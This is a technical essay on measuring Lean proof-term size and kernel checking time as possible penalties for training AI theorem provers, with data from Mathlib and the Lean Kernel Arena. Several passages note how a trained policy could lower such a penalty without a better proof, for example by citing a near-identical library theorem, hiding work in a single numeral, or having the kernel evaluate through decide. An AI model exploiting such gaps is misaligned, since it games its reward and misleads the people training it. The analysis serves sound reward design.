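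In a fourth listing from Gu and colleagues, the shortened script probably runs faster because it reduces search. It proves an inequality about the sides of a triangle with one call to `nlinarith`, which looks for a combination of the given facts and of products of pairs of them. The original script supplies 18 hints, and the shortened one keeps 6. Counting squares, the 18 hints alone give 171 possible products, and the 6 give 21. The running time fell from 5.57 to 1.20 seconds. Since the 6 hints were sufficient, the other 12 mainly gave the tactic more to search through. The proof term may have changed much less, because it needs only the facts that the final combination uses.

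`bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers, completely separates the search for a proof from the record of it. It passes the problem to a SAT solver, an outside program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. According to Lean's reference manual, the solver does the heavy search and returns a compact certificate, which Lean then verifies. Verification time depends on the size of the certificate.

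The record can also be too large to check, even when Lean has nothing to search for. In *Do better than `grind`/`grobner`*, Weiyi Wang (2026) asked for help with a set of polynomial identities that were too large for Lean's tactics. Wang used the computer algebra system Sage to find the multipliers, but they came to several hundred kilobytes, and Lean ran out of stack space while checking them.

A penalty on term size would do little to discourage wasteful search, while a penalty on the computation used in elaboration would count both the search and the work of building the term.

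### Why script length gives no useful bound

Slides from Lean (2026) on `grind` and other automation include the line "Better tactics = shorter proofs". This is true of scripts, but a better tactic may produce a larger or smaller term than the steps it replaces. In Nikolaou's nineteen proofs, the number of term nodes per script token ranges from 0.13 to 45. The lowest values come from proofs with much of their content in auxiliary declarations. Citing a library theorem has a similar effect. One proof that there are infinitely many primes has 50 tokens but only 21 nodes, because it relies on a theorem already in Mathlib.

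Counting the statement as part of the text's length doesn't help much. In the `interval_cases` example, each extra digit in the bound on n multiplies the number of cases by ten, so the term's size can grow exponentially with that length.

If scripts may define new tactics, no formula can give the size of the largest term that a script of a given length can produce. Tactics are programs, and Lean's tactic language can express any computation. A short tactic can therefore evaluate any proposed formula and then pad a trivial proof until it is one node larger than the predicted maximum.

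Predicting what a standard tactic will do is also hard in practice. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained four models to choose the right case split from features available before `grind` makes the split. None did better than random choice. The researchers concluded that such features don't capture whether a split will produce too many cases, because this only becomes apparent when the tactic runs. A training system that penalizes term size therefore has to elaborate each proof and measure the resulting term.

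The only general limit on term size comes from Lean's timeout, which is set in heartbeats. Lean allocates memory for every new node, so a heartbeat limit also limits how many different nodes a tactic can create. This restricts the term's shared size but not its tree size, because a term can reuse the same part any number of times.

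## Counting the size of a proof term

The size of a proof term is the number of nodes in it, which depends heavily on whether one counts repeated parts every time they occur (tree size) or only once (shared size). For at least one theorem in Lean's own library, the two sizes differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

### Tree size and shared size

Tree size counts every occurrence. Lean builds terms from a few kinds of node, and for the most common ones the recursion is:

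- T(*c*) = 1 if *c* is a variable or a name, such as the name of a lemma;
- T(*f a*) = 1 + T(*f*) + T(*a*) for a function *f* applied to an argument *a*;
- T(fun *x* : *A* => *b*) = 1 + T(*A*) + T(*b*) for a function whose input *x* has type *A*.

Shared size counts each different subterm once. It is the number of elements in Sub(*e*), the set of all subterms of *e* including *e* itself:

- Sub(*c*) = {*c*};
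- Sub(*f a*) = {*f a*} ∪ Sub(*f*) ∪ Sub(*a*);
- Sub(fun *x* : *A* => *b*) = {fun *x* : *A* => *b*} ∪ Sub(*A*) ∪ Sub(*b*).

A program computes this by walking through the term, recording every subterm it meets and skipping any that it has already recorded.

Researchers in automated reasoning use the same two measures. *Learning from Łukasiewicz and Meredith* (Wernhard and Bibel, 2021) defines them for condensed detachment, a logical system with a single inference rule, D, which combines two proofs into one. The tree size is the number of times a proof uses D. The compacted size is the number of distinct subterms that contain D. *Lemmas* (2023) gives the example D(D(1, D(1, 1)), D(D(1, 1), 1)), where 1 stands for an axiom. This proof has a tree size of 5 but a compacted size of 4, because D(1, 1) occurs twice. One of the proofs that Wernhard and Bibel analyze has a tree size of 491 and a compacted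 size of 31.

The gap can grow exponentially. Suppose h is a proof of p. Then the pair t₁ = ⟨h, h⟩ proves p ∧ p, the pair t₂ = ⟨t₁, t₁⟩ proves (p ∧ p) ∧ (p ∧ p), and so on, with each level using the previous one twice. If a pair counts as one node and one ignores the propositions, then:

T(tₙ) = 2 · T(tₙ₋₁) + 1, starting from T(h) = 1, so T(tₙ) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1

S(tₙ) = S(tₙ₋₁) + 1, starting from S(h) = 1, so S(tₙ) = n + 1

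*Counting the size of a structure* (Porncharoenwase, 2021) builds the same pattern as a data type in Lean. It lists 3, 7, 15 and 31 nodes for the first four levels as trees, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 with sharing. At level 30, the tree has 2,147,483,647 nodes and the shared form has 31. Real Lean terms apply a function to one argument at a time, so each pair needs two application nodes and a reference to `And.intro`. This changes the formulas to 2ⁿ⁺² − 3 for the tree, which still grows exponentially, and 2n + 2 for the shared form, which still grows linearly.

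### Two Lean theorems

Massot's example from Lean 3 is the proof that a · 1 = a (`rat.mul_one`), whose 111-character script became a term of 7,751 characters. When Massot asked for a better measure than characters, Mario Carneiro suggested counting nodes and wrote a function that returned 2,256. Carneiro then pointed out that this function counts duplicate subproofs too often. A second function, which removes duplicates, returned 633.

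Carneiro's second function still adds 1 each time a subterm reappears, so 633 is somewhat more than the number of different subterms. For t₄ in the example above, his rule would give 9, while the shared size is 5 and the tree size is 31. Both of his functions also count universe levels, the annotations that arrange Lean's types in a hierarchy. Anyone who reports a term size therefore has to say what counts as a node and how much a repeated subterm adds.

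A theorem behind `bv_decide`, the tactic for fixed-width binary numbers, shows a much larger gap. In *huge expressions*, Paulino (2025) tried to count the nodes in its statement and proof, but the program didn't finish on his computer. On another user's machine, a compiled version used 50 to 70 GB of memory and counted about 28 billion nodes. Paulino's computer could still check the theorem in a second or two. Henrik Böving explained that the program was counting the term as a tree, whereas the term in memory shares many common parts.

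Sebastian Ullrich then showed how to get the sizes from Lean directly:

```
set_option pp.exprSizes true in
#print name_of_the_theorem
```

For this theorem, Lean printed `[size 2575268672/6967/6967]`. According to *Options*, a reference list of Lean's settings, the three numbers are the size disregarding sharing, the size with sharing and the size with maximal sharing. The first is the tree size, which here is about 370,000 times the other two. The second depends on how Lean stores the term in memory, where identical parts may be separate objects. The third counts identical parts only once, so it is the shared size defined above. The last two numbers are equal here because Lean had already merged all identical parts.

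The function `numObjs` also counts the objects in memory. According to Lean's documentation, its result depends on the memory representation, and it is recommended mainly for diagnosing performance problems. Two copies of the same term could therefore get different values, so the size with maximal sharing is a better basis for a penalty. In response to Piotrowski's (2025) question, *measuring proof efficiency*, Wojciech Nawrocki mentioned `numObjs` as a crude option but warned that terms of the same size can take drastically different times to check.

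Nobody in Paulino's discussion explained why one count gave 28 billion and the other 2.6 billion. His function included the theorem's statement, which may account for the difference. Another possibility is that Lean's display uses a 32-bit counter, which returns to 0 after 4,294,967,295. If the counter restarted six times, the real tree size would be 2,575,268,672 + 6 · 2³² = 28,345,072,448, which is consistent with the reported 28 billion. This is weak evidence, because with a total known only to the nearest billion, some number of restarts would fit by chance about one time in four.

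Recomputing the tree size with integers of unlimited length would settle the question. A program can do this without visiting billions of nodes by computing T once for each different subterm and reusing the result whenever that subterm reappears, which takes about 7,000 steps for this proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) uses this method to get exact sizes for terms too large for any computer to write out.

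### How much repetition ordinary proofs contain

Aryal compiled Mathlib and 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, and measured about 143,000 human and 26,000 AI-written proofs of at least ten steps. Storing every repeated subproof once would halve the size of only 2.1% of the Mathlib proofs. Most of these are computations. For example, one theorem states that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8-by-8 table of integers from the theory of Lie algebras, has determinant 1. Its proof has 561,653 nodes as a tree but 8,156 when repeated subproofs are stored once, because a tactic produces the same subproof many times.

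These counts cover only proof steps and leave out the types, formulas and instances that each step mentions. Carneiro's count for `rat.mul_one` includes them, and it falls by 72% when he removes duplicates. Much of the repetition in Lean terms therefore probably comes from the arguments that Lean fills in automatically, and less from the reasoning. So if a penalty counts every node of the term, the 2.1% doesn't justify ignoring sharing.

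### Proofs spread over several declarations

Accounting for sharing within one term still leaves out content stored in other terms. If a policy proves a lemma and cites it in the main theorem, the citation is a single node however long the lemma's proof is. The same happens when Lean moves a tactic's proof into an auxiliary declaration, as it does for `omega`.

Suppose a main proof has 50 nodes, five of which cite a new lemma. The lemma's proof has 1,000 nodes and its statement has 20. If the terms have nothing else in common, there are three possible totals:

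| What one counts | Nodes |
|---|---|
| The main theorem's term only | 50 |
| Every new declaration once, with the lemma's statement | 1,070 |
| The main term with the lemma's proof copied in at each citation | 5,045 |

The first total leaves out the lemma's proof. The last counts it as if the argument were written out five times, which removes any reason to have a lemma. The middle total counts the proof once, so penalizing that total rewards reuse, and it is the right one to penalize for most purposes.

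To define it in general, let E be the set of declarations that existed before Lean elaborated the policy's text. Start from the main theorem, follow every name in its term, and continue through the declarations found in this way, but stop at any that belong to E. The result is a set N that contains the theorem and all the new declarations it depends on. The size of the submission is then the number of different subterms in:

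- the proof or definition of every declaration in N;
- the statement or type of every declaration in N except the main theorem, whose statement the policy did not choose.

Wernhard and Bibel extend compacted size from one proof to a set of proofs by counting each distinct subterm once across the whole set.

With this definition, it no longer matters whether Lean or the policy put part of a proof into a separate declaration. Aryal folded the lemmas that Lean splits off automatically back into their original proofs for a similar reason, to avoid counting these proofs twice. Following the names also avoids counting unused declarations. When a policy defines a new function or data type, Lean generates facts about it, and most proofs need only a few of them. The disadvantage is that this method also leaves out unused lemmas written by the policy, which a count of the text would include.

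The total has to exclude the existing library, which would be far larger than everything else. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) measured every element of Mathlib in two ways. Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in its own definition, and its unwrapped length is the number of primitive symbols left after every reference is fully expanded. Wrapped length stays about the same at any distance from the foundations, but unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level of dependency, as in the example with the pairs. The longest element, a theorem of algebraic geometry, expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. If a penalty counted the library in expanded form, a policy could change its score enormously by citing one lemma instead of another, and nothing it wrote itself would have a visible effect.

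If the count excludes the library, a policy can still keep its term small by citing a deep theorem whose proof is not counted. This is usually desirable, since Lean has already checked the theorem and a mathematician would cite it too. It becomes a problem if the training is meant to make the policy find an argument itself, because citing a library theorem nearly identical to the goal gives the smallest term.

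A policy can also leave work to the kernel. A term built by `decide` stays about the same size whether the kernel's evaluation takes ten steps or ten million. Lean stores a natural-number literal as a single node, however many digits it has, so a policy could pack a long certificate into one huge number and have the kernel decode it. Term size doesn't reflect the length of the number or the work of decoding it, so it can't replace measuring the checking itself.

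### What happens when one removes the lemmas

Copying in a lemma's proof at each citation, as in the last row of the table, is the first step in a procedure that logicians have studied since the 1930s. They call the use of an intermediate result a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved that in standard systems of first-order logic one can always eliminate the cuts, so lemmas are never strictly necessary. As Aryal recounts, Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov later showed that, in the worst case, the proof without cuts is larger than any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of the original, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

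A doubling at each step gives only a single exponential. Towers arise when a lemma is general enough to apply to other lemmas, or to itself. In Lean one can write:

```
theorem twice (q : Prop) (g : q → q) : q → q :=
  fun x => g (g x)
```

`twice` turns an argument g from q to q into one that uses g two times in a row. If f is an argument from p to p, then `twice p f` uses f two times. q can be any proposition, including p → p, and `twice p` is an argument from p → p to p → p. So `twice (p → p) (twice p) f` is also valid, and it uses f four times. A third `twice` raises the number of uses to 16, a fourth to 65,536, and a fifth to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has 19,729 digits.

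Replacing the name `twice` with its proof adds only a few nodes per use. The term becomes very large when one also carries out the substitutions, which writes out f(f(…f(x)…)) in full. Sharing doesn't help because each nested expression contains a different number of f's, so no two are identical. A lemma can therefore save far more than sharing, because it covers cases that have the same form but are not identical. Aryal notes that his measurements of repetition miss this saving for the same reason.

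The `twice` proof is only an illustration, because x on its own already proves p. In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), which Aryal summarizes, George Boolos gave an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas, while any proof without them would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

Working proofs are rarely like this, and many intermediate claims don't shorten the term at all. Suppose a script uses `have` to prove a claim by a subproof of size s, and then uses the claim u times. With the claim, the term contains the subproof once, u references to it and one node that introduces the name. Without it, the term contains u copies of the subproof. Naming the claim therefore makes the tree smaller only if

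(u − 1) · s > u + 1.

A claim that the proof uses only once never satisfies this condition. It adds even more to the size of Lean's full term, because that term also includes the claim's statement, which Aryal's count of proof steps leaves out.

Aryal found that 74% of the intermediate claims in Mathlib and 82% of those in OpenAI's proofs are used exactly once. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. But by Aryal's averages, deleting every claim that adds more to a proof's size than it saves would shrink OpenAI's proofs by only about 5% and Mathlib's by about 1%. A penalty on tree size would encourage a policy to delete named steps, which often help a reader follow the argument, for a small reduction in size.

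The AI-written proofs also miss some savings. Aryal estimated how much a proof could shrink if its author named every repeated subproof worth naming, and how much of that reduction the author's own claims achieved. Mathlib achieves 73% of the possible reduction and OpenAI's library 31%. Part of the difference comes from automation, since no author can name a subproof inside a certificate that a tactic produces. In proofs that call no automation, the figures are 86% and 55%. Counting each repeated part once would hide this difference, because a policy would get the same score whether or not it named the part.

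### An experiment with a simpler kernel

The lemmas a tactic uses can affect the size of the proof term much more than anything in the script. Peano Lab is a small educational proof assistant for Peano arithmetic, a theory that defines addition and multiplication of natural numbers by a few recursive equations. Its *compact_arith* documents an attempt to shrink the proof that n(n + 1) is always even, or formally that for every n there is an x with n(n + 1) = 2x.

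The original script has 18 tactics. It first proves by induction that n² + n = 2x has a solution, then rewrites n² + n as n(n + 1). Two calls to a general `ring` tactic do the algebra in the induction step. The finished proof has 30,030 nodes. The first `ring` call increased the partial proof from 35 nodes to 18,651, and the second added another 11,362. Each time, the tactic derived the rearrangements it needed from general laws such as commutativity, and Peano Lab copied the proofs of those laws into the result.

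The developers replaced `ring` with `compact_arith`, a tactic that searches a small set of identities chosen to fit the recursive equations, such as (S a) · b = a · b + b, where S a is the number after a. The tactic compares candidates by their size after expanding all helper lemmas, because a short reference to a large lemma would not make the finished proof smaller. The new script has 13 tactics and produces 180 nodes, about 1/167 of the original number. Both scripts follow the same mathematical plan, so almost all of the reduction comes from how the tactics prove the arithmetic. Counting tactics instead of nodes would have shown a reduction of 28%.

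Peano Lab measures tree size as |p| = 1 + the sum of |q| over the direct subproofs q of p. This suits its kernel, which checks a repeated subproof again at every occurrence. Sharing identical parts in memory would save space but wouldn't reduce checking, and the developers warn against confusing a count of unique subtrees with a count of expanded nodes. Lean's kernel can't be visiting every occurrence, because it checked the `bv_decide` theorem in a second or two. For Lean, shared size therefore better indicates how much the kernel has to process.

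The count also leaves out the arithmetic expressions and formulas inside each proof step, so a proof could contain enormous formulas and still have a low count. Trying every proof with fewer than 180 nodes would never end, because infinitely many of them differ only in their formulas. The developers call 180 the smallest size they have found and do not claim that it is the minimum.

### Other proof assistants

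Metamath, a much simpler system than Lean, stores a proof as a list of references to axioms, hypotheses and earlier theorems. The checker makes the required substitutions, with no tactics to run and no definitions to unfold, so the length of the stored proof is close to the number of steps the checker performs. However, the proof format can mark a repeated part for reuse, which again raises the question of how to count it. In the discussion of `rat.mul_one`, Arndt Schnabel mentioned that he had plotted step counts for Metamath's main library, with duplicates included, on a logarithmic scale.

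Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant, normally keeps no full proof term. Only its kernel can create theorems, and it carries out each inference as the proof runs, so the steps need not be stored for a later check. Users can have Isabelle record proof terms, but this takes more time and memory. Without a recorded term, a length penalty would have to be based on a count of the kernel's inferences while the proof runs, including any that a tactic makes during a failed attempt.

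## What the kernel does and why a small term can be slow to check

A small proof term can take the kernel longer to check than a large one. The kernel infers the types of the term's parts and compares them with the types they should have. To compare two types, it may have to evaluate a function, and the size of the term doesn't limit how many steps that takes.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark that runs 36 checkers on the same tests, includes small examples of many of these steps and a test with all of Mathlib. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, a discussion thread about the project, Breitner, Hanson and colleagues (2026) say that each checker receives an exported proof, so no tactics run. Every expression node has its own numbered entry in the export, which other entries refer to by number. The file's size is therefore a rough guide to the shared size of a theorem together with everything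 it depends on.

The Arena reports virtual CPU time, which is the number of processor instructions a checker executes divided by 6 billion per second. A result of 2.18 seconds therefore stands for about 13 billion instructions. This measure makes results from different machines easier to compare, but running a checker's work in parallel doesn't lower its reported time. The figures below date from 28 November 2026, when the current round was still open. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that results are only really comparable within a round, because the checkers, tests and Lean version change between rounds.

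Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists times of about 32 milliseconds for the official kernel, version 4.35.0, even on files of a few kilobytes. Most of that is probably startup time, so on the smallest tests only the time above 32 milliseconds is useful for measuring checking.

### Inferring types

A variable or a name has the type in its declaration. For `fun x : A => b`, the kernel assumes that x has type A, infers a type B for b, and returns the function type (x : A) → B. For an application *f a*, it does the following:

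1. It infers the type of *f* and, if necessary, unfolds it until it has the form (x : A) → B.
2. It infers the type of *a*.
3. It checks that this type is definitionally equal to A.
4. It returns B with *a* in place of x.

For example, the library lemma `Nat.succ_pos` has the type (n : Nat) → 0 < succ n, where succ n is the number after n. Step 4 gives `Nat.succ_pos 5` the type 0 < succ 5. If the theorem to prove is 0 < 6, the kernel must still check that succ 5 and 6 are the same number.

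Step 3 requires a comparison for every application, and a checker that skips it can accept a proof of a false statement. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-prop"*, `Wrapper` is a structure whose only field is a proof of False. The test's term builds a `Wrapper` from a proof of True and then reads the field. A checker that only infers types would give the field the type False and accept the term, but one that also compares the argument's type with the expected type would reject it because True does not match False.

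The kernel also saves the types it infers and reuses them when the same subterm appears again. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/app-lam"* tests this reuse. Its term has n levels, and each level applies a constant to two identical functions that contain the level below. Without saved types, the work doubles at every level, as tree size did in the example with the nested pairs. With saved types, a checker handles each level once, but it may still have to substitute into the body of each function, and the bodies get longer with depth. That makes n substitutions into bodies of up to about n nodes, or about n² operations. Whether a checker has to do this work depends on how it represents bound variables. The official kernel takes 4.87 seconds and 1.4 GB of memory for the test, while nano-lean, a checker written in Rust, takes 6.91 milliseconds and 64 MB. So the number of nodes isn't enough to predict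 the time even for type inference, the part of the work that follows the term's structure most closely.

### Definitional equality

Two expressions are definitionally equal if the kernel's built-in rules make them the same. The main rules are:

- a function applied to an argument equals its body with the argument put in;
- a name equals its definition;
- a recursive function applied to 0 or to a successor equals the matching case of its definition;
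- any two proofs of the same proposition are equal (proof irrelevance).

Definitional equality affects typing through the conversion rule. If t has type A, and A and B are definitionally equal, then t also has type B, with no change to t. A rewrite with `congrArg` adds nodes to the term for every layer it passes through, but a conversion adds none, however many steps the kernel takes to confirm that A and B are definitionally equal.

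Suppose someone defines the natural numbers from zero and successor alone, with the usual recursive definitions of multiplication and powers, and wants to prove that 2²⁰ = 4¹⁰. The term `Eq.refl (2^20)` proves 2²⁰ = 2²⁰, and the conversion rule lets it count as a proof of 2²⁰ = 4¹⁰ because the two sides are definitionally equal. The term has only a few dozen nodes, but each side evaluates to 1,048,576 nested applications of successor. With Lean's own natural numbers, the same proof checks almost instantly because the kernel has special routines for arithmetic on numerals. Checking time therefore depends on which definition of the numbers the theorem uses, even though the two proof terms look almost alike.

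In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/church-numerals"*, the kernel compares 120 · 121 with 121 · 120, where each number k is a function that applies another function k times. Multiplying out each side takes 14,520 steps, and the test is built so that no two steps can share a result. The file is only 9.6 KB. The official kernel takes 51.3 milliseconds, about 19 milliseconds more than its startup time, or roughly a microsecond per step. At that rate, an evaluation of around a million steps would add a second to the check, and a policy can easily trigger one with a one-line script.

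### The order in which a checker compares

A checker rarely has to evaluate everything. If the two terms being compared start with the same function, it can compare the arguments, or it can unfold the function and compare the results. It has to choose before it is clear which is faster.

Comparing expressions before unfolding them can greatly reduce the work. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/identical-nesting"* has the same expression on both sides, 30 nested calls of a function that expands into 16 calls of a simpler one. A checker that detects the match finishes in about 30 steps, but one that starts unfolding the calls one at a time can face a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the depth. The official kernel takes 32.5 milliseconds, so it evidently avoids this growth.

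Two other tests pull in opposite directions. Both use a function `count` that needs about k² steps to evaluate at k:

- Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/args-before-unfold"* compares `count 1000` with `count (999 + 1)`. The arguments agree after about 1,000 steps, so it is best to compare them and leave `count` alone.
- Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/discarded-argument"* compares `dropArg (count 200)` with `dropArg (count 201)`, where `dropArg` returns zero for every input. Here it is best to unfold `dropArg` at once. Comparing the arguments costs about n² steps and only establishes that they differ, which doesn't matter.

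The official kernel takes 40.3 milliseconds for the first and 169 for the second, even though the numbers in the second are five times smaller. One would expect this from a kernel that tries the arguments first. nano-lean takes about a millisecond or less for each, so a checker can check both quickly.

Even the order of a pair's components can affect checking time. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/refute-cheap-first"* contains the false claim that (false, `count 200`) equals (true, `count 201`). The first components are immediately distinguishable, while the second require a long evaluation to tell apart. The official kernel rejects the claim in 41.2 milliseconds, but needs 180 milliseconds when the components are swapped. The Arena also quotes measurements by Courant and Leroy for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, which took 4 microseconds with one order and 0.61 seconds with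 the other, about 150,000 times as long.

Proof irrelevance is another shortcut. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/irrelevance-before-evaluation"*, the checker must compare a proof of True that would take about n² steps to evaluate with the standard proof of True. A checker that applies proof irrelevance first doesn't need to evaluate anything, but it normally has to confirm that the two proofs prove the same proposition. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental checker that skips this step when the proofs are arguments in the same position of the same function, on the grounds that their types must then agree if the other arguments do. It rejected all 49 invalid proofs in the test suite at the time and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones.

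None of these choices affects the term. A policy penalized for kernel time could reduce that time by reordering a pair or by giving a function an argument that the kernel compares easily. Such changes make the proof faster to check with one checker but may not improve it in any other way.

### Proof by computation

Tactics can use the conversion rule on purpose. A tactic can name a procedure that decides the question and have the kernel run it, rather than write out the steps of an argument.

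Take the earlier claim that n² < 10,000 for every natural number n below 10. The term from `interval_cases` has a separate proof for each value. The `decide` tactic instead produces a term of the form:

```
@of_decide_eq_true p inst (@Eq.refl Bool true)
```

Here p is the claim and `inst` is a procedure that tests it for each n and returns true or false. The lemma `of_decide_eq_true` turns a proof that the procedure returns true into a proof of p. But the proof in the term, `Eq.refl true`, only shows that true = true. The kernel accepts it only if the procedure's result is definitionally equal to `true`, which it checks by running the procedure. If one of the ten values failed the test, the result would be false and the kernel would reject the term.

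Raising the bound from 10 to 100 adds ninety cases to the `interval_cases` term but changes only a numeral in the `decide` term. The kernel still has to do more work to check either one.

Plain `decide` evaluates the decision procedure twice, once during elaboration and once in the kernel. `decide +kernel` skips the evaluation during elaboration, which usually makes it faster. It also proves some goals on which plain `decide` fails, because the kernel can unfold definitions that the elaborator does not unfold. `native_decide` runs compiled code and admits the result as an axiom, so the kernel has almost nothing left to check.

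| Proof | What the term contains | Where the work happens | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| `interval_cases n <;> norm_num` | a proof of each case | tactics build every case, and the kernel checks it | the kernel |
| `decide` | the name of a procedure | elaboration and kernel each evaluate the procedure | the kernel |
| `decide +kernel` | the name of a procedure | the kernel evaluates the procedure | the kernel |
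| `native_decide` | a reference to an axiom | Lean compiles and runs the procedure during elaboration | the kernel, the compiler and the compiled code |

The extra trust in the last row is considerable. Lean lets programmers replace a function's definition with different, faster code in compiled programs, and the kernel never checks that the two agree. An error in the replacement or in the compiler could therefore let `native_decide` prove something false. An independent checker doesn't protect against this, because it has to accept the same axiom.

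Proof by computation also works for statements about variables, where there is no finite list of cases. In proof by reflection, the tactic translates the statement into data, such as a list of coefficients, and cites a library theorem that a particular calculation on such data gives correct answers. The kernel then performs the calculation. Kyle Miller reported in June 2025 that `grind` proved (X + 1)¹¹ = X¹¹ + 1 for polynomials with coefficients modulo 11 in 28 milliseconds. A proof term with explicit steps would have to justify the expansion of the left side and the disappearance of each middle coefficient (11, 55, 165, 330 and 462, each twice), all of which are divisible by 11. Miller concluded from the generated proof that `grind` had instead converted both sides to an efficient polynomial type and had the kernel evaluate them.

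Explicit steps still have an advantage, because a tactic such as `ring` runs as compiled code, which is much faster than evaluation in the kernel, and the kernel only has to check the steps the tactic recorded. With reflection, the kernel runs the algorithm itself. Reflection tends to be the better choice when the record would be long and the algorithm is simple, provided that the algorithm was written with the kernel in mind. Weiyi Wang, whose polynomial identities had been too large for Lean's tactics, tried reflection in January 2026 with a basic implementation of polynomials for the kernel to evaluate. The attempt caused a stack overflow, even after Wang had raised all the adjustable limits. Wang commented that it is hard to make something the kernel can evaluate at all, let alone efficiently.

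### File size and checking time

In the Arena's larger tests, size and checking time are only loosely related. The table's last column shows how many times faster nano-lean is than the official kernel.

| Test | Exported file | Official kernel | Seconds per MB | nano-lean faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mathlib` | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 0.34 | 32 times |
| `grind-ring-5` | 9.9 MB | 2.18 s | 0.22 | 10 times |
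| `grind-field-kernel-cancel` | 2.3 MB | 25.8 s | 11 | 12 times |
| `magma-list-deep-n21` | 1.2 MB | 2.70 s | 2.3 | 55 times |
| `magma-list-deep-n36` | 1.2 MB | 35.5 s | 30 | 83 times |
| `proj-applied-struct` | 110.6 KB | 14.0 s | 127 | 11,318 times |

According to Lean's description, `grind-ring-5` is a theorem with a rather large proof term that needs fast reduction (evaluation). Yet the official kernel takes almost 12 times as long to check `grind-field-kernel-cancel`, whose file is less than a quarter of the size. The two `magma` tests have files of the same size to the nearest tenth of a megabyte, but one takes 13 times as long as the other. Per megabyte, the slowest test in the table takes almost 600 times as long as the fastest.

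These proofs are atypical, since many of the Arena's performance tests were designed to slow a checker down. A random sample of theorems would probably show a much closer relation between term size and checking time. But reinforcement learning doesn't sample proofs at random, and a penalty on term size can steer a policy toward those that combine a small term with a long evaluation. `decide` makes such proofs easy to write.

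### The same term in different checkers

nano-lean checks Mathlib in 63.0 seconds, against 33.7 minutes for the official kernel. This isn't because it checks less carefully, at least as far as the Arena's tests can tell: like the official kernel, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the suite and accepts all 150 valid ones.

Some of the speed difference between checkers comes from ordinary engineering. At one point nanoda, another checker written in Rust, was almost twice as fast as the official kernel on Mathlib. Its author, Chris Bailey, told Breitner and colleagues that nanoda only has to check proofs, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management. He thought its way of numbering variables might also help it reuse saved results, but called this more speculative.

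The official kernel takes 14.0 seconds to check `proj-applied-struct`, while nano-lean takes about 1.2 milliseconds. Better engineering can't explain this difference. con-agua, which is written in x86-64 assembly language, is only 14% faster on it than the official kernel. eink0rn, a Haskell program that isn't especially fast in general (it needs 29.5 minutes for Mathlib), is 2,430 times faster than the official kernel. The slow checkers most likely evaluate something that the fast ones don't.

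Checkers that use the same algorithm have the same weak points. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is a Lean version of the official C++ kernel and, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, benefits from the same algorithmic improvements. On `app-lam`, the test of saved types, both checkers take 4.87 seconds and 1.4 GB.

The speed ratio between two checkers varies from test to test, so you can't convert one checker's times into another's. On Mathlib, gruszka is 26 times faster than the official kernel, but it takes a third longer than the official kernel on a test about matrix products. nanobruijn checks Mathlib in 13.1 minutes but needs 6.34 seconds for `grind-ring-5`, almost three times as long as the official kernel. On `unfold-before-literal`, nano-lean is 5.5 times faster than the official kernel, while gruszka is 2,768 times faster.

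A different checker could therefore reverse the order of two proofs ranked by kernel time. A designer who wants to keep a library quick to build should measure with the official kernel, because that is what Lean runs. If the aim is to avoid proofs that are hard to check in general, taking the lowest time from several checkers would be safer, because it would at least disregard slowness caused by one program's choices.

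### Is the kernel a bottleneck?

For most proofs, Lean's kernel probably accounts for little of the time a user waits. In Rocq, the kernel checks the whole term when a user ends a proof with the command `Qed`. Ho and Carneiro (2024), in *Time spent on checking proof terms*, discuss why this often causes a noticeable wait. Son Ho had never experienced such a wait in Lean, even with fairly large proofs. Carneiro answered that Lean, unlike Rocq, doesn't do much computation at the end of a proof. He said the Lean kernel does recheck the term, but this is usually not a bottleneck.

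The Arena's figures are consistent with that. The official kernel took 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib's roughly 418,000 theorems and definitions, an average of about 5 milliseconds each. Tactics often run for much longer. Several of the competition proofs in the earlier sections took seconds to compile, though those times include kernel checking.

However, checking can take far longer than the 5-millisecond average. `grind-field-kernel-cancel` alone takes as long as about 5,000 average Mathlib declarations. Carneiro's remark dates from August 2024, before `grind` became available, and `grind` leaves more evaluation to the kernel than a tactic like `ring` does. A likely reason for the wait in Rocq is that its users rely more on proof by computation. If provers trained on Lean started doing the same, their users could face similar waits.

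The Arena never runs the tactics, so it can't give the kernel's share of the total. A designer can measure that share for the proofs at hand. In reply to Piotrowski, Wojciech Nawrocki posted a few lines of code that take a finished declaration, submit a copy to the kernel under a new name and count the heartbeats this uses. The code first turns off asynchronous elaboration, which Nawrocki called critical because Lean otherwise carries on without waiting for the kernel and the count misses the work. For the same reason, in current versions of Lean the kernel may have a lot to do even when the user notices no wait.

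`rfl` is the usual way to tell Lean that two sides are equal by definition. In 2024, Damiano Testa suggested replacing it throughout Mathlib with a version that reports its heartbeats, to find facts that are true by definition but slow to confirm. Kyle Miller added that `decide` is an indirect source of such facts. This search would measure the elaborator, whose procedure for checking definitional equality is separate from the kernel's. The two procedures can differ widely in speed on the same comparison, so a `rfl` that passes quickly during elaboration may take seconds in the kernel.

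### What a penalty on kernel time misses

Kernel time leaves out the search for a proof. Take the claim that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime. A short proof term can contain the two factors:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

The kernel multiplies two numerals and compares the result, which takes almost no time. A tactic that searches for the smaller factor by trying every odd number would try almost 97 million numbers before finding it. The kernel would take the same time if the policy had written the factors into the script.

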